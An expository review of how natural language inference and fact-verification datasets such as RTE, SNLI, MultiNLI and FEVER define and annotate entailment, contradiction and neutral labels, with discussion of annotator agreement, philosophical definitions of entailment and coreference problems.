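# How natural language inference and fact verification datasets define support

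## Premises, claims and labels: the background

In natural language inference, a person or a computer program reads two short texts and decides whether the second follows from the first (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction), or does neither (neutral). Fact verification is a related task that starts with a single sentence, which may be true or false. The person or program looks for evidence in a source such as Wikipedia and decides whether the evidence supports the sentence, refutes it, or is not enough to decide. Researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, have collected hundreds of thousands of labelled examples for each task. They use these datasets to train models and to compare them on standard tests, called benchmarks.

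### One pair and one claim

The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) pairs the sentence "A soccer game with multiple males playing" with "Some men are playing a sport." The first sentence is the premise, or given text, and the second is the hypothesis, which people judge against the premise. All five people who labelled this pair chose entailment, although the males could be boys. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) describe how they took the premises from captions of Flickr photographs. They kept the photographs out of the process so that a reader could recover each label from the words alone.

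The best-known fact verification dataset is FEVER, short for Fact Extraction and VERification. *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (Bekoulis, Papagiannopoulou and Deligiannis, 2020) reproduces one of its sentences, "Claire Danes is wedded to an actor from England." The sentence being checked is the claim, and the passages or table cells it is checked against are the evidence. Here the evidence is two sentences from Wikipedia. The article on Danes names her husband, the actor Hugh Dancy, and the article on Dancy describes him as English. The verdict requires both sentences, since the first doesn't give his nationality and the second doesn't mention the marriage. Together they form an evidence set, a group of sentences or cells that suffices for a verdict, which here is "supported".

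Fact verification, unlike natural language inference, requires someone to find the text that a claim is judged against. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), who introduced the dataset in *FEVER*, call this the key difference between the tasks. A FEVER system receives a claim and a full Wikipedia snapshot. Most systems retrieve documents that look relevant, select sentences from them, and then label the claim against those sentences. The last step is natural language inference, with the retrieved sentences as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis. For that step, Thorne and colleagues used a model that had already done well on SNLI.

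### The two label schemes

The labels in natural language inference and fact verification correspond almost one to one. The verification examples below come from *nli fever*, a version of FEVER that recasts every claim as an inference problem. It is hosted on Hugging Face, a website for datasets and models.

| Inference label | Example from SNLI | Verification label | Example from FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
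| Entailment | "A soccer game with multiple males playing" / "Some men are playing a sport" | Supported | "The Boston Celtics play their home games at TD Garden"; Wikipedia names the same arena |
| Contradiction | "A black race car starts up in front of a crowd of people" / "A man is driving down a lonely road" | Refuted | "Stranger Things is set in Bloomington, Indiana"; Wikipedia gives the fictional town of Hawkins |
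| Neutral | "A smiling costumed woman is holding an umbrella" / "A happy woman in a fairy costume holds an umbrella" | Not enough information (NEI) | "Harold Ramis was a veteran"; Wikipedia describes an actor, director, writer and comedian |

The converted data stores the claim in a column named "premise" and the evidence in a column named "hypothesis", the reverse of normal usage.

The labels in the bottom row, "neutral" and NEI, match least closely. "Neutral" describes how two given texts relate, so other texts don't affect whether it is correct. NEI depends on a search of Wikipedia. Thorne and colleagues told their annotators to use it when no amount of information there could settle the claim, so an NEI label can turn out to be wrong if someone later finds a sentence that the annotator missed. The annotators recorded no evidence for NEI claims, so anyone who converts FEVER into inference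 pairs has to take a passage from somewhere else. A few rows of the converted data have no passage at all. For example, the claim "Marilyn Monroe worked with Warner Brothers" is labeled neutral without a passage to compare it with.

Even when there is a passage, it can be hard to predict which of the lower two rows a claim falls in. The same collection pairs the claim "Adrienne Bailon is an accountant" with a sentence that lists her as a singer-songwriter, actress, dancer and television personality, and labels the claim refuted. Yet this sentence, like the one about Ramis, only lists other occupations. It doesn't rule out that she is also an accountant, though perhaps people find that less likely than a comedian being a veteran.

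### From FraCaS to FEVEROUS

The datasets that matter most for the history of these labels appeared over twenty-five years:

- 1996: the FraCaS test suite, the product of a research project on the semantics of natural language, posed 346 small problems with the answers "yes", "no" and "don't know", which MacCartney later put into machine-readable form as *The FraCaS Textual Inference Problem Set*.
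- 2005: the first Recognising Textual Entailment (RTE) challenge, which Dagan, Glickman and Magnini (2006) describe in *The PASCAL Recognising Textual Entailment Challenge*, had research teams mark 800 test pairs as True or False; the series ran until 2011 and gained a three-label version in 2008, according to the *Survey of NLU Benchmarks Diagnosing Linguistic Phenomena* (2025).
- 2015: SNLI brought the number of pairs to 570,152, about a hundred times more than any earlier resource of its type, which was enough to train neural networks.
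- 2018: MultiNLI, which had circulated since 2017, extended the same method from photo captions to ten kinds of English.
- 2018: FEVER added the search for evidence, with 185,445 claims checked against the introductory sections of Wikipedia articles.
- 2021: FEVEROUS, by Aly, Guo and colleagues (2021), widened the evidence to whole articles and to table cells, with 87,026 longer claims.

MultiNLI was the standard inference benchmark for several years. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) introduced it in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* to address two problems they saw in SNLI. SNLI's captions describe concrete visible scenes, so they rarely contain words about time, belief or obligation, and the best models already came within a few percentage points of human accuracy. MultiNLI has 433,000 pairs, with premises from ten genres, including telephone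 calls, fiction, travel guides, government documents and the report of the 9/11 Commission. Five of the genres appear only in the development and test sets, so researchers can test how a model handles unfamiliar kinds of text.

MultiNLI was harder than SNLI. ESIM, among the best models of its day, reached 86.7% on SNLI after training on SNLI, but only about 72% on MultiNLI after training on MultiNLI. When Williams and colleagues trained it on MultiNLI and tested it on SNLI, it scored only 60.7%. The two corpora use the same three labels and very similar instructions, so a model evidently learns a good deal from a dataset besides the meaning of its labels. SNLI is still treated as the easy case. *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (2026) uses it as the favourable end of a comparison because its premises are single captions with a small, concrete vocabulary.

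### Gold labels, baselines and kappa

The gold label is the label that a dataset treats as correct. For about a tenth of SNLI, including all the test pairs, Bowman and colleagues collected five judgments per pair and took as gold any label with at least three votes. The pair about the woman with the umbrella received three votes for neutral, one for entailment and one for contradiction, so its gold label is neutral, and a model that answers "entailment" is marked wrong. About 2% of the pairs had no label with three votes, and the researchers left these out of their experiments. For the rest of the corpus, the label is the one the hypothesis writer intended. In FEVER, the label usually comes from a single trained annotator.

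Accuracy is the share of examples on which a model's answer matches the gold label. It means little without a baseline for comparison, usually the majority baseline, which is the accuracy of a program that always answers with the most frequent label. On SNLI's test set this is 34.3%, because the three labels are almost equally common. FEVER's test set has equal numbers of each label, so its baseline is 33%. In FEVEROUS, 56% of all claims are supported and only 5% are NEI, so the baseline over the whole dataset is 56%. The baseline also changes when researchers merge labels. If contradiction and neutral become a single class, "not entailed", SNLI's baseline rises to 66%.

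Agreement between annotators needs a similar correction, and the usual one is kappa. Moons and Vandervieren (2025), in *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects*, give the general formula:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

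In the first RTE challenge, for example, two judges labelled each pair True or False. The pairs were split about evenly between the two answers, and the judges agreed on roughly 80% of them. By chance, the judges would both say True a quarter of the time and both say False a quarter of the time, so chance agreement, Pe, is 0.5. Kappa is then (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6, the figure that Dagan and colleagues report. If both judges had instead answered True 90% of the time, chance agreement would be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the same 80% agreement would give a kappa of about −0.11.

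With more than two annotators, researchers use a version devised by the statistician Joseph Fleiss. It calculates the fraction of annotator pairs that agree on each item, then averages these fractions over all items. Five annotators make ten pairs. All ten agree on the soccer game example, but only the three pairs among the "neutral" voters agree on the umbrella example, which gives 0.3.

Bowman and colleagues report a Fleiss kappa of 0.70 for SNLI and Thorne and colleagues 0.68 for FEVER, while Aly and colleagues report a kappa of 0.65 for FEVEROUS. The differences come mostly from the correction for chance. If the samples had the same mix of labels as the full datasets, two annotators agreed about 80% of the time in all three cases before any filtering or voting, as they did in the RTE challenge. That is a respectable result for FEVER and FEVEROUS, whose annotators had to find the evidence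 as well as judge it.

### Why the labels matter beyond these tasks

A model trained on SNLI or FEVER learns what counts as support from the gold labels, without an explicit definition. Training adjusts the model until its answers match those labels, so it learns whatever rule the annotators followed, including any oddities. Benchmark scores also measure agreement with the annotators, so the model that agrees with them most often scores highest. In practice, the annotators' instructions therefore determine what a model trained or scored on a dataset treats as support.

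The instructions differ between datasets. Dagan and colleagues counted a hypothesis as entailed if a typical reader would infer that it is "most likely true", while Bowman and colleagues had workers write sentences that were "definitely" true. The verification datasets also differ. Suppose the claim is that Shakira is Canadian and the evidence is a Wikipedia sentence that calls her a Colombian singer. Under FEVER's guidelines the verdict is "not enough information" (NEI), because a person can hold two citizenships. Under FEVEROUS's guidelines the claim is refuted, because a reader who knew the evidence would feel misled by it. A model that correctly learned one dataset's guidelines would therefore be marked wrong on such examples in the other.

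Rules of this kind also carry over from one dataset to another. For the last step of their baseline system, Aly and colleagues used a language model already trained on several inference datasets. Its verdicts on Wikipedia claims therefore started from a notion of entailment that the annotators of those datasets had applied to different sentences.

The inference datasets are no longer major benchmarks. The results listed in the Stanford NLP Group's *The Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) Corpus* rise from 78.2% in 2015 to 93.1% in 2021, above the 89.0% rate at which individual annotators matched the gold label. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) found in *Lost in Inference* that GPT-3 was the only large language model whose developers had reported an inference score at release.

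The labels have stayed in use longer than the leaderboards. Annotators for *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) still chose between entailment, contradiction and neutral, with entailment defined as "definitely true given the premise". Developers also use this scheme to build verifiers, which are models that take a text and a claim and output whether the text supports the claim. They use these verifiers to check what language models write. A verifier trained on pairs like those of the first RTE challenge will tend to accept a sentence that its source makes very probable but not certain, while one trained on a stricter rule would not.

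## What annotators mean by "entails"

Logicians and linguists traditionally say that a text entails a hypothesis if the hypothesis is true in every possible world in which the text is true. A possible world is any way things could have been, however unlikely, so one conceivable exception defeats an entailment. Dagan and colleagues, who organised the first RTE challenge, used a weaker definition, under which a text T entails a hypothesis H if "typically, a human reading T would infer that H is most likely ...".

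Many pairs satisfy both definitions. For example, if iTunes software has seen strong sales in Europe, then there have been strong sales for iTunes in Europe, and neither can be true without the other. But the classical definition depends only on the meanings of the two sentences, whereas the RTE definition also depends on who is reading, what they know and how much doubt they tolerate.

The organisers chose the looser definition with applications such as search and question answering in mind. *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop* (2005), from the European research network PASCAL, gives the example of someone asking what Peugeot manufactures. A sentence about a politician's visit to Peugeot's newly renovated car factory answers the question well enough, although a company could conceivably own a car factory and make no cars. The 2005 definition required only that people could infer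 the meaning of the hypothesis from the meaning of the text, and didn't mention likelihood. However, the instructions to annotators already allowed inferences that were very probable but not certain, and Dagan and colleagues published a definition that matched them in 2006.

### True but not certain

Dagan and colleagues point to four pairs that have the label True although the hypothesis could be false:

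| Text (shortened) | Hypothesis | How the hypothesis could be false |
|---|---|---|
| Yemen is an Arab, Islamic and independent sovereign state | The national language of Yemen is Arabic | An Arab state could have a different national language, or none |
| A shootout in May 1993 killed Cardinal Posadas Ocampo | The cardinal died in 1993 | He could have died of his wounds in 1994 |
| The government claims that two out of three Americans are fat | Two out of three Americans are fat | The government could be wrong |
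| People first settled the site of Jakarta "perhaps as early as the 5th century AD" | People first settled it as early as the 5th century AD | The settlements could be later |

In the first two rows, the reader has to add knowledge about the world. Little is needed for the cardinal, since a reader would need a special reason to think that he survived for seven months or more. More is needed for Yemen. The guidelines let annotators assume common knowledge, such as that a company has a CEO and that a CEO is an employee, but not highly specific facts, such as the price Yahoo paid for the company Overture. The national language of Yemen is somewhere between the two. An annotator who already knew that Yemenis speak Arabic may also have judged the hypothesis true without using the text.

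In the last two rows, the hypothesis is more certain than the text. The text about Americans only reports what the government claims, so anyone who infers that two-thirds of Americans are fat has to trust the government's figures. The Jakarta hypothesis drops the word "perhaps". In these examples at least, the annotators accepted hypotheses that were more certain than the text, but not one that was wider in scope. They labeled the step from "Time Warner is the world's largest media and Internet company" to "Time Warner is the world's largest company" False, in keeping with a guideline that the text must support every part of the hypothesis.

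Other labels are open to dispute too. The annotators accepted "Google goes public" as entailed by "Google files for its long awaited IPO", although a company can withdraw its filing. They rejected "Bush left the White House" for a text in which Bush returned there, even though nobody can return to a place without having left it. Presumably they took the hypothesis to describe the same moment as the text.

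### What the organisers threw out

The annotator who created a pair judged it first. A second annotator then judged it without seeing the news story or other source it came from. The two disagreed on about 20% of the pairs, which the organisers discarded. One organiser then reviewed the rest and removed another 13% of the original pairs because they looked controversial. This left 567 development pairs and 800 test pairs, about two thirds of the original set, so the annotators must have created roughly 2,000.

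Agreement on the remaining pairs was high. Three teams in the challenge independently labelled some of them and matched the gold labels on 95% of the whole test set, 96% of about a third of it, and 91% of a sample of the development set. These figures are weak evidence of how well the definition works on an arbitrary pair, because the organisers had already removed the pairs on which readers disagreed. They had also told annotators to avoid examples whose hypothesis was somewhat probable but not clearly very probable. The dataset therefore provides little guidance on how probable a hypothesis must be to count as "most likely" true. Glickman and others proposed defining entailment in terms of probability, but the annotators gave only True or False.

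### From logic to inference

More than a decade later, a philosopher and three co-authors went back to the definition itself. Korman, Mack and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Textual Entailment*, take one definition after another and look for a pair on which it gives a plainly wrong verdict. They begin with definitions from logic:

- **Material implication:** T implies H unless T is true and H is false. On this definition "Albany is the capital of New York" entails "Austin is the capital of Texas", simply because both are true.
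- **Strict implication:** it is impossible for T to be true and H false. This is the classical definition in other words. It handles the Albany pair correctly, since Texas could have had a different capital. However, a text that contradicts itself now entails everything, because it can never be true. Every text also entails the sentence that El Paso either is or isn't the Texan capital, which can never be false.
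- **Relevant implication:** T strictly implies H, and the deduction makes use of everything in T. The El Paso sentence no longer follows from every text, because its proof needs no premises. But a list of mathematical axioms still entails every theorem that takes all of them to prove, including theorems that nobody has proved yet.
- **Doxastic implication:** nobody could believe T without believing H. This is too strict, because "There are Algerians in Paris" no longer entails "There are Algerians in France". Someone might think that Paris is in Italy. It is also too loose, because a contradiction that nobody can believe again entails everything.

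Requiring both relevant and doxastic implication doesn't help, since the pair about Algerians still fails.

The RTE definition gives the right answer in all these cases. Typical readers know where Paris is, and they don't draw conclusions about Texas from a sentence about New York. The definition also covers what people convey without stating it. From "Most of the passengers in the crash last year survived", readers infer that some passengers died. "Most" is logically compatible with "all", but readers assume the writer would have said "all" if everyone had survived.

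Even so, Korman and colleagues find four problems with the RTE definition, and repair it each time:

1. A typical person who reads "Lions are dangerous" would infer "I am reading something right now". That inference comes from the act of reading, so they require the reader to infer the hypothesis from the text itself.
2. From "All your base are belong to us", a reader would infer that the author isn't a native English speaker. That inference comes from the grammar, so they require the reader to infer the hypothesis from the proposition that the text expresses, meaning what it asserts.
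3. "Charles was enjoying a relaxing bath" entails that Charles doesn't have ablutophobia, an extreme fear of bathing. Hardly any reader would draw this conclusion, because most have never heard of the condition. They therefore require only that the reader would be justified in inferring it, which roughly means that the inference would be reasonable given what the reader knows.
4. From "John entered a million-ticket raffle", a reader would be justified in inferring that John most probably lost. But the text doesn't entail "John lost the raffle", since it leaves open who won. They therefore remove the reference to probability, so that the reader must be justified in inferring that John lost, and not merely that he probably did.

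After these repairs, a text T entails a hypothesis if "typically, a human reading T would be justified in inferring" the hypothesis from it. Korman and colleagues' final definition is also relative to a group of readers, because what a reader can reasonably infer depends on what that reader knows. "Ferrous sulfate heptahydrate is green" entails "FeSO4·7H2O is green" for chemists, who know that these are two names for one compound, but not for most other people. Similarly, "Phil Rudd is from Tauranga" entails "Phil Rudd is from New Zealand" for New Zealanders.

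The resulting relation differs from logical entailment. It isn't transitive, because each line of a hundred-step proof may obviously follow from the line before even though no ordinary reader could get from the first line to the last. Adding to a text can also cancel an entailment. In the children's book *The Giving Tree*, the sentence "And the tree was happy" entails that the tree was happy until one reads the next sentence, "But not really." An annotator's verdict can therefore depend on how much of the source they see. An entailment label is also no evidence that the text is true, because people can infer things they don't believe. One can infer that the moon is made of cheese from the statement that it is made of green cheese, without believing either.

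### Whether "justified" helps

The word "justified" makes it possible for most readers to be wrong. Suppose most people thought Sydney was the capital of Australia. Under the original RTE definition, "The minister flew to the Australian capital" would then entail "The minister flew to Sydney", because a typical reader would infer it. Under the revised definition it would not, because the inference would rest on a mistake. Some distinction like this is needed to call a gold label wrong when most annotators chose it.

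However, the problem that led Korman and colleagues to introduce the word "justified" hardly arises in annotation. A casual reader of the sentence about Charles doesn't think of ablutophobia, but an annotator has the hypothesis on the screen. Korman and colleagues mention that one could instead define entailment by what a person would infer after reading both texts. This definition would solve the problem without appealing to justification, and it also fairly describes what annotators do.

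The raffle is a harder case, because the probability that John lost is 999,999 in a million. It is probably no more likely that the cardinal died in 1993, yet that inference seems justified and the one about the raffle doesn't. So a high probability can't be enough to justify an inference. Korman and colleagues explain the raffle by noting that someone wins, and that there is no good reason to think it isn't John. This explanation is plausible, but philosophers have argued about such lotteries for decades, and annotators can hardly be expected to agree on the principle behind it.

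The revised definition gives mixed results on the other RTE pairs. It works better for the Jakarta pair, since a reader who knows only that something is "perhaps" true isn't justified in dropping the "perhaps". For the pair about overweight Americans, annotators would have to judge how far a reader should trust the government instead of how likely the hypothesis is. For the Yemen pair, the answer depends on which group of readers one chooses and what they know about Arab states. Korman and colleagues argued from examples and didn't run an annotation study, so it is unclear whether annotators would agree more often if their instructions contained the word "justified".

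### Precise categories or ordinary judgment

The first RTE challenge set off an argument about whether its labels needed a firmer basis in linguistics. Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch (2005), in *Local Textual Inference: can it be defined or circumscribed?*, wanted to separate the kinds of inference that the challenge had combined. *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (2020) summarises their point that, besides entailments, the challenge's pairs often involve conventional implicatures, conversational implicatures and world knowledge.

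"John bought a novel" entails "John bought a book" because of what the words mean. "Even Anna passed the exam" suggests that Anna was unlikely to pass, which is a conventional implicature because it comes from the word "even". "Most passengers survived" suggests that some died, which is a conversational implicature because it rests on what a cooperative writer would have said. Inferring that something in Paris is in France requires world knowledge. Zaenen and her co-authors also objected that some RTE pairs shouldn't count as inferences, because they demand a great deal of knowledge that not every reader has.

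Manning's reply the following year, listed in his *Papers and publications* as a Stanford manuscript, had the same main title, *Local Textual Inference*. In the subtitle, Manning conceded that such inference is hard to delimit, but added that "you know it when you see it" and that language processing needs it. Manning (2006) described the task in *Robust Textual Inference*, a talk announcement, as drawing conclusions from a text "as a human would", with whatever common sense that requires. Manning's paper emphasised practical uses. For instance, a search on whether mobile phones affect male fertility should find an article reporting that they can lower a man's sperm count, although the query and the article share almost no words.

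Both sides thought "entailment" was a poor name for the task. According to *Similarity between Units of Natural Language* (2022), Manning thought standard theories of linguistic semantics were sometimes inappropriate for the task, but he didn't clearly assign it to pragmatics (the study of how people use language) either. The two sides disagreed about whether researchers should define the task's boundaries in advance or rely on readers to recognise a good inference.

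Vanderwende and colleagues at Microsoft Research manually analyzed the test pairs from the first challenge to determine what a perfect system would need to label each one correctly. According to PASCAL's proceedings, grammar alone would be enough for 37% of the pairs, and grammar with a thesaurus for 49%. About half of the pairs required something more, so a benchmark confined to grammar and word meaning would have left out much of what Manning wanted systems to do.

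Separate categories would still have been informative, because ordinary judgment can remove entailments as well as add them. Korman and colleagues cite a pair from the guidelines to the fifth RTE challenge. The text reports that 30 people were killed in a train accident, and the hypothesis is that 27 people died in one. The hypothesis follows logically, since if 30 people died, then 27 did. The guidelines nevertheless count it as not entailed, presumably because people take "27 people died" to mean exactly 27. A label for the type of inference would show whether a pair was marked as not entailed because of its literal meaning or because of an implicature like this one. Annotators would still have to decide how probable a hypothesis must be, though. The pair about Yemen would belong under world knowledge, but they would need to judge whether the inference was good enough.

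### From "most likely" to "definitely"

SNLI followed the approach of Manning, one of its co-authors. Bowman and colleagues relied on ordinary people and did not ask them to identify types of inference, but they changed the question in other ways. They showed paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk the caption of a photograph without the photograph. Using only the caption and what they knew about the world, the workers had to write three new captions: one that was "definitely a true description of the photo", one that was possibly true, and one that was "definitely a false description".

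The instructions illustrated this with the caption "Two dogs are running through a field." The example of a true caption was "There are animals outdoors", and the example of a possible one was "Some puppies are running to catch a stick." The false example was "The pets are sitting on a couch", because the dogs can't be running and sitting at the same time.

The RTE annotators judged what a reader would infer from a text, while the SNLI workers considered what was true of a scene they knew only from its caption. The SNLI workers also started with a label and wrote a sentence to fit it, which tends to produce clear examples but leaves traces of the label in the wording. They had a third label for hypotheses that were likely but uncertain, which the RTE annotators had to call either True or False. By SNLI's standard, the Jakarta hypothesis is possibly true, and on a strict reading, so is the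 one about the cardinal.

"Definitely" is still weaker than "in every possible world". For instance, the soccer pair counts as entailment even though the males could be boys. In everyday English, people call something definite when they see no real reason to doubt it, and the instructions required no more than that.

Bowman and colleagues then had other workers check 56,951 of the pairs. Each of these pairs received five votes, four from these workers and one from the writer's intended label. The researchers found and deleted some random guesses in an early batch, then admitted only about 30 trusted workers. For most of this check, the typical human reader in the RTE definition was therefore replaced by a small group the researchers had selected. Following Korman and colleagues, one could say that SNLI defines entailment relative to this group.

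All five votes agreed for 58% of the checked SNLI pairs, though agreement varied by label. The majority confirmed the writer's label for 91% and chose a different one for about 7%. SNLI kept disputed pairs if at least three people chose the same label, whereas the RTE organisers removed every pair on which their two judges disagreed. At the same rate, voting would have changed about 35,000 labels in the unchecked nine-tenths of the corpus.

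Five votes also give only a rough estimate of what people typically infer. Suppose that 60% of all readers would choose entailment for a certain pair. Among five randomly chosen readers, at least three would choose entailment only about 68% of the time. Otherwise, the pair would get a different gold label or none.

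## Contradiction and neutrality

In the first RTE challenges, annotators marked each pair of text and hypothesis True or False. They used False both when the text conflicted with the hypothesis and when it didn't settle whether the hypothesis was true. Anyone checking a statement needs to tell these cases apart, because only a conflict is a reason to reject the statement rather than keep looking.

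### From two labels to three

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tried a finer division in a 2007 pilot task, where systems answered "yes", "no" or "unknown" and had to justify their answers. In 2008 the organisers of the fourth challenge moved the three-way decision into the main task. *The Fourth PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* (Giampiccolo, Dang and colleagues) named the labels entailment, contradiction and unknown. FraCaS had offered three answers in 1996, but *Reverse-engineering NLI* (Blanck, Noble and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) dates the standard use of three labels to the 2008 challenge.

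These pairs from the 2008 test set would all have been False under the old scheme:

| Text (shortened) | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Falling food prices pushed down the UK's inflation rate | Food prices are on the increase | Contradiction |
| British Airways, already Europe's third-largest airline, is in merger talks with Iberia | Iberia is Europe's third-largest airline | Contradiction |
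| Admiral Kuroyedov was in charge of the Russian navy when the submarine Kursk sank | Kuroyedov caused the Kursk disaster | Unknown |
| A tornado killed four people at a boy scout camp in Iowa | Four boy scouts were killed by a tornado | Unknown |

The airline pair is a contradiction only because two airlines can't both be third. A person can have more than one occupation, so the FEVER claim that Adrienne Bailon is an accountant was hard to classify.

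Half of the 1,000 test pairs were entailments, 35% were unknown and 15% were contradictions. A program that always answered "entailment" would have scored 50%. The average system scored 50.7% and the best scored 68.5%. When the organisers merged contradiction and unknown, the best system's score rose only to 72%, so most of its errors were in judging whether the text entailed the hypothesis.

Three annotators judged each pair, and the organisers again discarded the pairs on which the annotators disagreed. Often one annotator had overlooked a detail that made the hypothesis more specific than the text. In other cases, the annotators disagreed about whether the text contradicted the hypothesis or only failed to establish it.

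### How strong a conflict has to be

In logic, two sentences contradict each other if they can't both be true. De Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning (2008), in *Finding contradictions in text*, required only that they be "extremely unlikely to be true simultaneously". The RTE definition of entailment was similarly loose, requiring the hypothesis to be "most likely true" rather than certain.

Under the looser definition, further information can remove a contradiction. "Cassie hates coffee" seems to conflict with "She buys coffee everyday", but both can be true if her job includes fetching coffee for her colleagues. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2026), in *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs*, tested how often language models could find such explanations. They started with 275 MultiNLI pairs for which contradiction was the most common answer among 100 annotators. The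 annotators were not unanimous on any pair, and on average 62% chose contradiction. Contradictions in general are less doubtful than this suggests, because the pairs came from a collection of examples on which only three of five earlier annotators had agreed.

A judge model also labeled 195 of these pairs contradictory. An explanation succeeded if it didn't contradict the premise and if the judge labeled the hypothesis as following from the premise and explanation together. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most successful of the 13 models, produced such an explanation for about 63% of the pairs. An annotator who thinks of one has a reason to choose neutral, and an annotator who doesn't will probably choose contradiction.

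### The same boat or another one

Bowman and colleagues describe a more basic difficulty with coreference, meaning whether two expressions refer to the same thing. Suppose one sentence reports that a boat sank in the Pacific, and another that a boat sank in the Atlantic. The two contradict each other if they are about the same boat and the same sinking. Otherwise both can be true, and the pair is neutral.

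A dataset needs a rule for such cases, and both simple rules cause problems. If annotators never assume that two sentences describe the same event, they will find contradictions only where one sentence makes a sweeping claim, such as that no man is chopping a log. If they always assume it, "Ruth Bader Ginsburg was appointed to the US Supreme Court" contradicts "I had a sandwich for lunch today", because no single event is both an appointment and a lunch. Entailment has the same problem, since "A tourist visited New York" entails "A tourist visited the city" only if the city is New York.

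SICK, an earlier corpus of 9,840 pairs made from picture captions, had no rule about whether the two sentences in a pair described the same thing. Its annotators had to decide for themselves whether "A fearful little boy is on a climbing wall" and "A fearful little boy is on the ground" were about one boy or two. In *Correcting Contradictions*, Kalouli, Real and de Paiva found 611 pairs that annotators had judged to be a contradiction in one direction but neutral or, in eight cases, an entailment in the other. These pairs are about 6% of the corpus, and a larger share of its contradictions, since more than half of all the pairs were neutral. Kalouli and colleagues attribute many of these labels to the word "a", which normally introduces someone new.

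As a compromise, Kalouli and colleagues corrected the labels by assuming a shared event only when each sentence made a single statement and the two were close in meaning. Under this rule, the two sentences about boats contradict each other, but the sentences about Ginsburg and the sandwich do not. Kalouli and colleagues admit that "close" is hard to define and that annotators may judge it differently.

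Bowman and colleagues instead had SNLI's workers write each hypothesis as another caption for the photograph that the premise described, which the workers did not see. This gave the workers a reason to treat both sentences as descriptions of one scene. Given "A dog is lying in the grass", a worker could assume that the dog was the most prominent one in the photograph, and very likely the only one. Bowman and colleagues considered the problem "greatly mitigated" but not completely solved.

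Treating both sentences as descriptions of the same photograph also made some unrelated sentences contradictory. All five annotators chose contradiction for a pair in which a black race car starts up in front of a crowd and a man drives down a lonely road. Both things could happen on the same afternoon in different places, but one picture couldn't show both.

### When the evidence comes from another document

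A sentence retrieved from Wikipedia may concern a different person or event from the claim. Chen, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference*, tested how inference models handle such sentences. They took claims from FEVER and from VitaminC, another verification dataset, and retrieved ten Wikipedia passages for each. A widely used inference model then labelled the claims against individual sentences. The researchers sampled 1,143 cases in which the model had answered "entailment" or "contradiction" using the wrong page, and labelled them by hand.

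They judged 905 of these pairs, or 79%, to be neutral. In one, the claim was that Wales has a large region rich in coal, and the retrieved sentence reported deposits of rare-earth elements in an unnamed place. The model had called this a contradiction. Another 135 pairs were ambiguous. For example, the claim that Sabbir Khan first directed a film in 2001 conflicts with a sentence saying that "he" did so in 2009, but only if "he" is Khan. The other 103 pairs were real entailments or contradictions. The sample contains only confident answers based on pages that were probably irrelevant, so the model's error rate in ordinary use would be lower.

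The training data evidently contributed to these errors. When Chen and colleagues trained a model on SNLI alone, it detected 94% of the real contradictions, but only 8% of the pairs it labeled as contradictions were real. That share was 16% for a model trained on five datasets together and 37% for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a general language model from 2023, though Gemini missed two fifths of the real contradictions.

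Chen and colleagues also tried removing training pairs whose label probably depended on an assumed shared scene, by dropping any entailment or contradiction pair whose sentences had few words in common. This raised the share of real contradictions among the five-dataset model's "contradiction" answers from 16% to 20%, and the share of neutral pairs it recognised from 54% to 69%. The filter is crude, because it would remove the race-car pair, whose sentences share only the word "a", but keep the pair about two boats, whose sentences differ in a single word.

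### Which logic the labels follow

If contradiction depends only on whether two sentences can be true together, their order shouldn't matter. Blanck and colleagues used rules like this to work out which logical definition best fits SNLI's labels. Material implication counts a pair as an entailment unless the premise is true and the hypothesis false. It fails because it allows no neutral pairs, which would need a true premise and a hypothesis that was both true and false.

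The two remaining candidates refer to possible situations. Let *a* be the premise and *b* the hypothesis, and let □ mean "in every possible situation" and ◇ "in at least one". On the strict reading, the labels are:

- entailment: □(*a* → *b*), so *b* is true wherever *a* is;
- contradiction: □(*a* → ¬*b*), so *b* is false wherever *a* is true;
- neutral: ◇(*a* ∧ *b*) ∧ ◇(*a* ∧ ¬*b*), so *a* leaves both options open.

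Under this reading, an impossible premise both entails and contradicts every hypothesis. The other reading, which Blanck and colleagues call existential import, requires the premise to be possible (◇*a*) for both entailment and contradiction, so each pair has exactly one label. SNLI's premises should all be possible, since each describes a real photograph.

Blanck and colleagues tested both readings on a strong inference model trained mainly on SNLI. They made new pairs by swapping premise and hypothesis, or by combining two pairs that shared a sentence, and counted only cases where the model had labelled the original pairs correctly.

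| Original labels | New pair | Expected label | Model's agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* entails *b*, *b* entails *c* | *a*, *c* | Entailment (both readings) | 96.8% |
| *a* entails *b*, *b* contradicts *c* | *a*, *c* | Contradiction (both readings) | 98.3% |
| *a* contradicts *b* | *b*, *a* | Contradiction (strict reading) | 79.5% |
| *a* contradicts *b* | *b*, *a* | Anything but entailment (existential import) | 99.6% |

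The top row tests transitivity, and the model nearly always passed. These chains have only two links, so the result doesn't conflict with Korman and colleagues' point that a reader can lose track of a hundred-step proof. The result may overstate the model's ability, because the model tended to repeat a label when it saw the same hypothesis again. When *a* was neutral towards *b* and *b* entailed *c*, it still answered "entailment" for *a* and *c* 59% of the time. That answer can be logically correct. For example, "dogs in a field" is neutral towards "puppies chasing a stick", but both entail "animals outdoors".

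Blanck and colleagues conclude that existential import fits the model better. The bottom two rows are weak evidence for this, because existential import allows two of the three labels there, while the strict reading allows only one. Much of the asymmetry seems to arise because the two sentences may not refer to the same person or thing. The researchers examined 50 contradictions that the model had relabelled neutral after the swap. In 25 of them, the new premise began with something like "The man" and the new hypothesis with "A man", who could be someone else. Among 50 pairs that remained contradictions, only 8 had this pattern.

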